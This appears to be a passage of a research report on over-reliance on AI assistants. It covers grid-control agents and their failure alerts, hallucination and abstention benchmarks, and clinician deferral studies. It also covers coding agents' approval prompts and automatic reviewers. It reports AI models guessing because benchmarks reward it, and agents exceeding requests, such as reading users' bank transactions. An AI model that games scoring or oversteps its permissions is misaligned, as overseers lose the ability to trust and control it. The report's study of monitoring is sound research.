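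Results from a rival team's later agent suggest that running a grid well and predicting one's own failures are separate abilities. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that this agent kept the grid running in 150 of 208 test weeks. Its operating score of 61.50 almost equals that of Artelys, but its alert score was only 44.61. The comparison is rough because the test weeks may have differed.

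Alert scores run from −300 to 100, and an agent also earns points for sending no alert about line failures it can handle, so a score of 61 does not mean that the agent foresaw 61% of its failures. Artelys explains how its agent chooses actions but not how it decides to send alerts, which makes the result hard to learn from.

It is also unclear whether an agent that gives good alerts in simulation would do so on a real grid. A second track of the competition tested agents on a more realistic simulator that they had not seen before. Artelys' score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after retraining. Those scores excluded alerts, so they show only that the agent's actions remained fairly effective. In unfamiliar conditions, an agent might keep acting reasonably but become much worse at recognising situations it cannot handle.

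### A separate model that predicts failure

Developers can train a second model to monitor an agent instead of relying on the agent's self-assessment. For *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2024), Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues collected almost 40,000 failures from three agents on a simulated grid with 118 substations. One agent did nothing, and the other two changed the connections inside substations to relieve overloads.

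For each failure, they took the state of the grid 5, 15 and 25 minutes beforehand. They added an equal number of heavily loaded moments that the grid survived. They then trained five kinds of model to sort the moments into four classes: survival, or failure in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model, built from many small decision trees, chose the right class in 82% of cases. It distinguished survival from failure in 87%, and did equally well on scenarios from a separate competition environment.

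The operator gets no warning if the model classes a coming failure as survival, and a false alarm if it classes a safe moment as a failure. Missed failures were most common at 25 minutes, when a warning would be most useful. Lehna and colleagues report that the model classed 38% of failures at that point as survival.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than one might expect from the 87%, because half of the test cases were failures and real failures are rare. Suppose the model catches 62% of failures 25 minutes ahead and gives a false alarm at 10% of safe moments. Among 100 failures and 100 safe moments, it would give 62 true alarms and 10 false ones. But if only 1 in 100 heavily loaded moments led to a failure, then in 10,000 such moments it would give 62 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 17 would be true.

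Some failures show no warning signs until it is too late to prevent them. About a tenth of them followed an attack on the same line, after which the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes. The agents could not prevent this because they had no way to reduce demand. An operator could disconnect some customers, so it would help to know beforehand that the assistant had no solution if this line was lost. The alerts in the 2023 competition can convey this, whereas forecasting whether the grid will fail requires guessing whether the attack will happen.

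A monitoring model also has to suit the agent it monitors. Around 60% of the two active agents' failures belonged to a group characterised by many changed substations, compared with 10% of the failures of the agent that did nothing. After a major update to an assistant, its developers would probably need to collect new failures and retrain the model. Otherwise the operator might rely on an alarm that detects only the old version's mistakes.

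Later work predicts what each possible action would do, rather than whether an agent will fail. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a model that represents the grid as a network and predicts five steps ahead. For every candidate action, including doing nothing, it predicts the flows, which lines will trip and the risk of a final collapse. A controller carries out the safest action, observes the result and plans again.

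This greatly reduced failures compared with doing nothing, though that baseline is easy to beat because the agent that did nothing failed in 99% of Lehna and colleagues' runs. The design could also support a clear no-recommendation signal. If every candidate action carries a high predicted risk, the assistant could report to the operator that it searched for a safe action and found none, and show which line it predicts will trip first.

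### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its GridOptions tool is one of the first AI-based assistants in the control room of a transmission company. It suggests ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours, usually by changing connections inside substations. Operators make every decision and carry out the actions themselves.

The tool offers several strategies with evidence for and against each, an approach known as evaluative AI. It searches for good solutions that differ from one another and scores them on several goals. For example, one strategy might need a single switching action but leave a line close to its limit, while another needs three actions and leaves more margin. An operator who knows a crew is working at one of the substations can take that into account when choosing.

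*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical sequence of steps. The operator first looks at what will happen under the current plan, finds the hours with overloads and checks which lines are affected. The operator opens the suggested strategies only after that, then compares their effects and looks up the exact switching actions. This order lets operators understand the problem before they see a solution, much as the safety net in German breast screening lets radiologists read the images first. It should also make a missing recommendation easier to notice, because the overload stays on the screen even if the tool finds no remedy.

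Viebahn and colleagues evaluated the tool with all eight of its users, all senior operators. The operators worked through 11 small tasks in individual sessions in the control room. Four operators completed the tasks without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The operators' average trust score on a questionnaire about AI tools was 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. They had little experience with AI and were neutral about relying on it.

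Three of the eight also did some larger tasks and rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and its workload at 0. These ratings may be too favourable, because the researchers chose two of the three for doing so well in the first session. The three operators followed nearly the same steps. They sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping a familiar check may be sensible, but it is also how complacency would first appear.

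Viebahn and colleagues write that the design reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but their evaluation did not test this. It included no cases where the AI gave poorer advice, which they acknowledge, and did not compare the design with a tool that makes a single recommendation. The trust score of 69 does not show this either, because whether it is too high or too low depends on how good the tool's advice is.

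*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) and *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) make the same claim. Neither paper adds a test, and Viebahn co-wrote all three papers, so the repetition should not count as further evidence.

Offering several options may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' flight simulator could also choose among several recommended airports, and most of those given only recommendations still over-relied on them. If all the options rest on the same forecast or grid model, they can share the same error. Comparing them would not reveal the error, and might leave an operator feeling that they had checked carefully.

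A test of GridOptions could give operators three kinds of case: one with good strategies, one where an outdated grid model makes every strategy look better than it is, and one where the tool finds no strategy. Half of the operators would see the full set of options and half would see a single recommendation. GridOptions has only eight users at TenneT, so the test would need operators from other companies to detect anything but a very large difference between the two groups.

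### Alerts that depend on the operator's plan

GridOptions gives advice but does not let operators refine it in a dialogue. Koster and colleagues watched TenneT operators at work, asked them to think aloud, and designed more interactive versions of the tool. They found that decisions depend heavily on how much time is left and how uncertain the forecast is. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the forecasts disagree. In real time the problem is clear, but they may have only minutes to act.

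Koster and colleagues' design for planning within the day is only a proposal. In it, the operator chooses a set of actions to take in stages as the forecast becomes clearer. The system then keeps recalculating with new forecasts and alerts the operator when conditions exceed the limits of the plan. Such an alert would be relevant almost by definition, because it would mean that a decision the operator has already made may no longer hold. The operator would also have less need to keep rechecking a plan that still works. But the operator would depend on the recalculation continuing, so the system would need a heartbeat monitor like the one grid companies now use for their alarm programs.

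The longer-term goal is hypervision, the single interface for tasks and advice that RTE's researchers proposed. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, envisions it as the central and perhaps only interface to the grid, combining many separate tools. This would save much manual cross-checking, but disagreement between sources can reveal an error. In 2003, the best evidence that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed came by phone from a company with its own measurements. A single interface should therefore show data from at least one independent source.

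### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

Much of this work is part of AI4REALNET, a European research project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of almost €4 million. It develops AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. In 2026 the project brought its power-grid software, under the name AINETUS, to LF Energy, which hosts open-source energy projects.

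Bessa's *AINETUS* lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the platform's "alarm functions". The software also includes agents that recommend actions, and an interface that notifies operators of risks and shows suggestions they can adopt. But LF Energy's *AINETUS* places the project at the "sandbox" stage and lists "smart alarm management", which would decide which alarms to show and when, only as future work.

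According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the EU's account of the project up to September 2025, researchers improved failure prediction with neural networks that represent the grid's connections. They also developed ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from knowing too little about a situation. One method, conformal prediction, uses a model's past errors to give each new prediction a range that contains the true value in, say, 90% of cases.

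Suppose the model predicts a line loading of 92%, with a range of 80% to 104%. The single figure looks safe, but the range includes an overload, so the assistant could flag the prediction as uncertain instead of showing "no action needed". The range contains the true loading 90% of the time, but only on average and only if new cases resemble the old ones. During an unusual storm the range may be too narrow, and the assistant would then understate the uncertainty when the operator most needs a warning.

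Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case from the project in which the assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent it from working fully autonomously. The alert signals that there is no recommendation and includes the reason, so the operator knows to get the missing measurements by phone or from another system.

Such an alert also has to arrive early enough for the operator to find another solution. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will trip at 14:30 and changing a power plant's output takes 15 minutes, the operator must decide by 14:15. Today, engineers usually explore solutions by hand and test them in a simulation. If that takes 20 minutes, the assistant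 must stop searching and alert the operator by 13:55. If it kept searching until 14:10, the operator would have only five minutes for this work, however clear the alert was.

Evidence from operators has lagged behind the software. CORDIS describes 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload and trust, but reports no results from trials with grid operators. In its list of the project's publications, only the title of the GridOptions evaluation indicates a study of a tool's users in a grid control room. According to Bessa's slides, the components were to be integrated on a computer at RTE in April 2026, with further software releases in September 2026 and March 2027. Those are steps towards a trial, but installing the software would not show how operators respond when it gives wrong advice or none.

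### What Article 14 asks of a grid assistant

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions.

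The Act requires awareness of the bias but does not limit how often operators may follow wrong advice. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual and holding a training session. In the flight-task experiments by Skitka's team, however, neither reminders nor training reduced omission errors. Article 14 also does not explicitly require a signal that the assistant has no recommendation, although its requirement that people be able to notice malfunctions is a good argument for reporting failures openly.

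Whether a grid assistant counts as high-risk depends on its function. The Act lists as high-risk any AI system that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. An assistant that warns of overloads or recommends emergency actions would probably qualify, because its failure could endanger people or property. A planning tool like GridOptions is a less clear case, because an operator has hours to examine its advice. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk.

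Developers may prefer to assume the rules apply. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes language-model agents that run grid simulations for engineers. It treats compliance with the Act and human oversight as necessary because grids are critical infrastructure. It also calls for a traceable record of what the agents did, which would let an engineer check a study's assumptions as well as its conclusion.

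The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses, which makes it the date for grid companies to plan around. In general, the Act covers high-risk systems already in service by the start date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. An assistant that enters a control room before the start date could therefore operate for years without meeting Article 14's requirements, unless its owner applies them voluntarily.

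## Chat assistants that say they do not know

A chat assistant that lacks an answer often writes one anyway, whereas a failed alarm program leaves the control room silent. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

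A user who believes a hallucination makes a commission error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. The invented cases looked like finished research, whereas if the assistant had returned nothing, the lawyers would have had to look for real ones.

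### Why a language model fills the gap

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and selects a likely one. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the likely tokens are dates, because dates follow such phrases in the training text. The model will produce a date even if the right one was never in that text. It will write "I don't know" only if training has made that response likely enough.

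Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make some errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof compares writing valid statements with sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and invalid ones. A language model can do the sorting too, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is high enough. If the model sorts badly, it must also write errors:

error rate in writing ≥ about 2 × error rate in sorting

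The bound is approximate and assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the training text, and that there are many more wrong statements than right ones. Birthdays fit well, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern distinguishes them.

For such arbitrary facts, the proof also gives an estimate of the error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many don't appear at all. If a fifth of the mentions in a large sample are of people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further mentions will be of people not mentioned before. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because each appears many times in the training text.

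These results apply to a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, and could teach it to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models discourages this.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still rank it below an answer containing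 a hallucination.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right one still earns 1 and a blank 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 70% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
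|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 at t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The rewards in the 2023 grid competition also created a threshold, favouring an alert when the chance of a blackout was above 1/7.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this practice because developers pay less attention to special tests for hallucination. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses often does best if the penalty is small, and a model that abstains often does best if it is large, so the ranking depends on information the models were not given. Stating the penalty lets one model do well in both cases, by guessing when the risk is low and abstaining when it is high.

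However, real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry expects the assistant to recognise that a wrong answer could be dangerous. A model that abstains correctly when told the penalty may still misjudge how serious an error would be when the user doesn't say.

### How often the models abstain

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This can work because a model that is guessing, as on the birthday question, is likely to guess differently the second time.

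They published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, and the model abstained on the remaining questions. The figures below are accurate to within a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
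| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the check, only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often. It did so on about half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro got so many more questions right that the two gave wrong answers about equally often. A low rate of wrong answers can come from knowing more or from abstaining more, and a user can't tell which from that rate alone.

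With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7, so roughly one in five of the extra abstentions withheld a right answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was about one in three. For all four models, the check is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would drop in a ranking based on accuracy.

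This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason models guess. Claude Opus 4.5's results show that a developer can release a model that abstains on a third of the questions. Users' preferences may also matter. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites research in which models optimised for helpfulness answered questions that had no answer.

Telling the four models the penalty for wrong answers made them abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made it worth answering only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

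Newer models can answer more questions correctly without abstaining more often. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, according to the website Live in the Future. Since 57% of the answers were right, that rate must refer to the remaining 43% of questions, which makes wrong answers a little under 40% of the total.

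Training models to reason step by step has mixed effects on how often they hallucinate and how well they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. But *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question, found that training for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. These findings can both be true, because reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. But reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday, and a model trained to work towards an answer may be less likely to stop without one.

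Results also depend on what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* uses a language model to judge responses, and counts "I don't know", strong expressions of doubt, and objections to the question as abstaining. A test with a definition this broad also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a model that hedged every answer would get a perfect score.

### How wording changes reliance

A model's internal probabilities can contain useful information about its errors, but the user sees only the text. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake polish for reliability, because current models default to fluent, confident prose and can add citations and a professional structure to a wrong answer. They also say that models tend to agree with the user, which makes an answer feel confirmed.

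*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, the gap narrowed and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

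Wording also matters. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Their over-reliance on wrong answers fell but did not disappear. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

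Participants in that experiment trusted the assistant less, and their own answers also improved. Lower trust alone would not have this effect, because people will reject good advice along with the bad if the assistant hedges on right answers as often as on wrong ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the wording helped because it changed with the model's confidence.

### What people decide when the AI defers to them

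Designers of assistants that abstain often assume that people who get no advice will decide as well as they would have without the assistant. Many simulations depend on this assumption because they combine an AI's output with decisions people made earlier, without knowing an AI would be involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

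The clinicians made treatment decisions for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each has its own treatment. A patient can have any combination of the three, so every case involved three decisions. The clinicians judged the first three cases alone and the next six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause. Half of those six cases included at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

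The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to two groups. One group saw every score, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Harmful score shown | AI deferred |
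|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians seem to have taken the message as mild evidence that the patient did not have the condition, much as mammogram readers did with unmarked images. They did so even though the message was an explicit signal of no recommendation and they had confirmed what it meant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the causes the AI did score came to mind more easily and drew attention away from the others.

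So people decided somewhat better after a deferral than with bad advice, but no better than without AI, and they made a different mix of errors. Compared with no AI, the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the 7-point drop in correct decisions was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change.

Experience with decision-support tools may help clinicians avoid missing treatments when an AI defers. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder after a deferral, at an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with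 1.17 without AI.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment on identifying wildlife, found that deferral could reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. In that experiment, the AI gave either all of its output or none. Chat assistants are often closer to the clinical case, because they may answer most of a question and express doubt about one part. A reader could easily act on the confident parts and neglect the uncertain one. A list of what the reader still has to check might help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

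How often an assistant abstains is therefore weak evidence of whether abstention works. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI agent is reliable enough for business use, makes the same point and evaluates the human and the AI together. Suppose an assistant handles 900 of 1,000 decisions itself, gets 18 wrong and defers on the other 100. If people were as accurate on those 100 as the clinicians were without AI, they would get 38 wrong, for a total of 56 errors. The total would be 63 with the accuracy measured after a deferral, and 68 if the assistant showed its bad advice instead of deferring. Deferral still prevents 5 errors in this example, but that is less than half of the 12 that a simulation would predict.

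### Caveats on every answer

Even if abstaining and hedging reduce over-reliance, adding a warning to every answer causes the same problem as an alarm that is nearly always false. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. We can compare three ways of hedging.

| Answers with a hedge | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | None |
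| 500 | 90 (18%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 150 | 70 (47%) | 30 of 850 (3.5%) |

In the first row, all 1,000 answers carry a warning, so the warning doesn't help the reader tell which ones are wrong. The reader can check every answer or ignore the warnings, and will soon ignore them. A permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes has the same problem. In one of the flight-task experiments by Skitka's team, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive and had no measurable effect. In the last row, almost half of the hedged answers are wrong, so checking those 150 answers finds 70 errors.

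But selective hedging makes advice without a warning more believable, as happened when the guidance bars returned on Air France 447. This is a drawback because the 30 errors in the last row have no warning.

The best number of hedges depends on how serious an error is and how long a check takes. Even 150 hedges may be too many for a quiz, while a user asking about drug doses may prefer 500, because that leaves only 10 errors unmarked. An assistant that hedges at the same rate in both settings will hedge too much or too little in at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues give the same reason for stating the penalty. This assumes that the model can estimate its own chances of being right, and the four models' negative scores show that they often overestimated those chances.

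### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. It lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" one level higher.

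According to Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper, OpenAI specifies only that a right answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. This ranking does not determine when a model should abstain, because it holds whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The model should almost always guess if the penalty is a hundredth of a point, and almost never if it is a hundred points. The four authors, three of whom did the work at OpenAI, call the ranking vague.

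*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about excessive caution. It asks Anthropic's Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when it is relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also lists unnecessary caveats and vague, over-cautious answers as faults, along with checking in too often during simple tasks, which matters more for agents that act on their own. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear instead of passing off a weaker answer as its best. In this report's terms, Claude should give a no-recommendation signal instead of failing silently.

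Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If the person has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude should take that into account. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to encourage independent thinking rather than reliance on itself.

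This test works better for dependence than for over-reliance on a particular answer. A user who decides on reflection not to check may still underestimate how often the assistant is wrong on questions like theirs. Neither OpenAI's ranking nor Anthropic's principles include a confidence threshold. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and Claude may not always behave as they intend.

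## Coding agents, approval prompts and growing trust

A wrong answer from a chat assistant does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent acts directly. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using the internet. If a programmer asks it to fix a login page, it might search the code, change three files, run the tests and report that the job is done. It could also delete the wrong folder or upload a password, and the finished code might show no trace of either.

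Programmers can supervise an agent in several ways. Under manual approval, the agent shows a prompt before an edit or a command, and the programmer allows or rejects it. Approving in bulk is quicker. In OpenAI's agent Codex, users can approve a single action or that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Users can also switch the prompts off, watch the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. A newer option is automatic review, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic began making this the default in its agent Claude Code in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

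### More automatic approval and more interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reports how users' supervision of the tool changes with experience. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

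Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

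Independent data give a different picture of whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so neither team's figures are a safe estimate for all users.

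### Over-reliance or a different way of watching

Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Some of the extra trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

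The same figures could also come from growing over-reliance, because an interruption rate includes only the errors that users stopped, not the ones they missed. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and the user interrupts half of those, for a rate of 5%. With experience, the user takes on harder tasks, and the agent goes wrong in 30% of turns. If the interruption rate rises to 9%, the user is stopping only 30% of the errors. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the rise. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start.

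A survey of 203 developers gives some support to the more worrying interpretation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action, developers who gave agents more independence also approved the action without close review more often. They did not make greater use of any safeguard. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were also more likely to approve at least one type of action without close review (70% against 43%), and this association remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. But 57% of the developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. All these answers are self-reported and may differ from what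 developers actually do.

To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions agents attempted and what share users stopped in time. A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the sessions of consenting users, and repeat this with the same users over several months. If experienced users have moved to watching for trouble, they should stop at least as many imitations as they did when they were new, even with automatic approval on. Randomly assigning users to manual or automatic approval would separate the effect of the mode from differences between the people who choose each one.

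### A prompt that users nearly always approve

Like an alarm, an approval prompt calls the user's attention to an action that could be dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

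A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does. But users can learn from so many harmless prompts to approve without reading. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous, a dangerous command takes eight hours to repair, and reading a prompt properly takes 15 seconds and catches 80% of the dangers. Each reading then saves an average of 46 seconds of repair work, about three times as long as the reading takes. Yet a programmer who approves 100 prompts a day without reading them will typically work for about a week before anything goes wrong. Alarm fatigue can therefore develop even where checking is clearly worthwhile.

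For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 programmers about coding agents' permission requests. About a third had become less careful over time and a fifth approved by default, although 48% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands.

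Like the students in the flight-task experiments, the testers had little to lose, because they worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result in an article explaining why it was making automatic review the default. Still, even if programmers working on their own code caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers, they would miss almost half of them.

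### Fewer prompts

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval only for actions with serious consequences. Many agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can work freely because they cannot reach anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, which sells it. All but 720 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval.

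Without such a design, users find their own ways to avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule by June 2026 that always allowed certain commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

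Showing people fewer approval prompts does not guarantee that they make better decisions about the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. One group decided on all 18 actions, while another decided on only 10 because an automatic reviewer had already allowed the other eight. All seven excessive actions were among those 10, so the share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%. Yet this group approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

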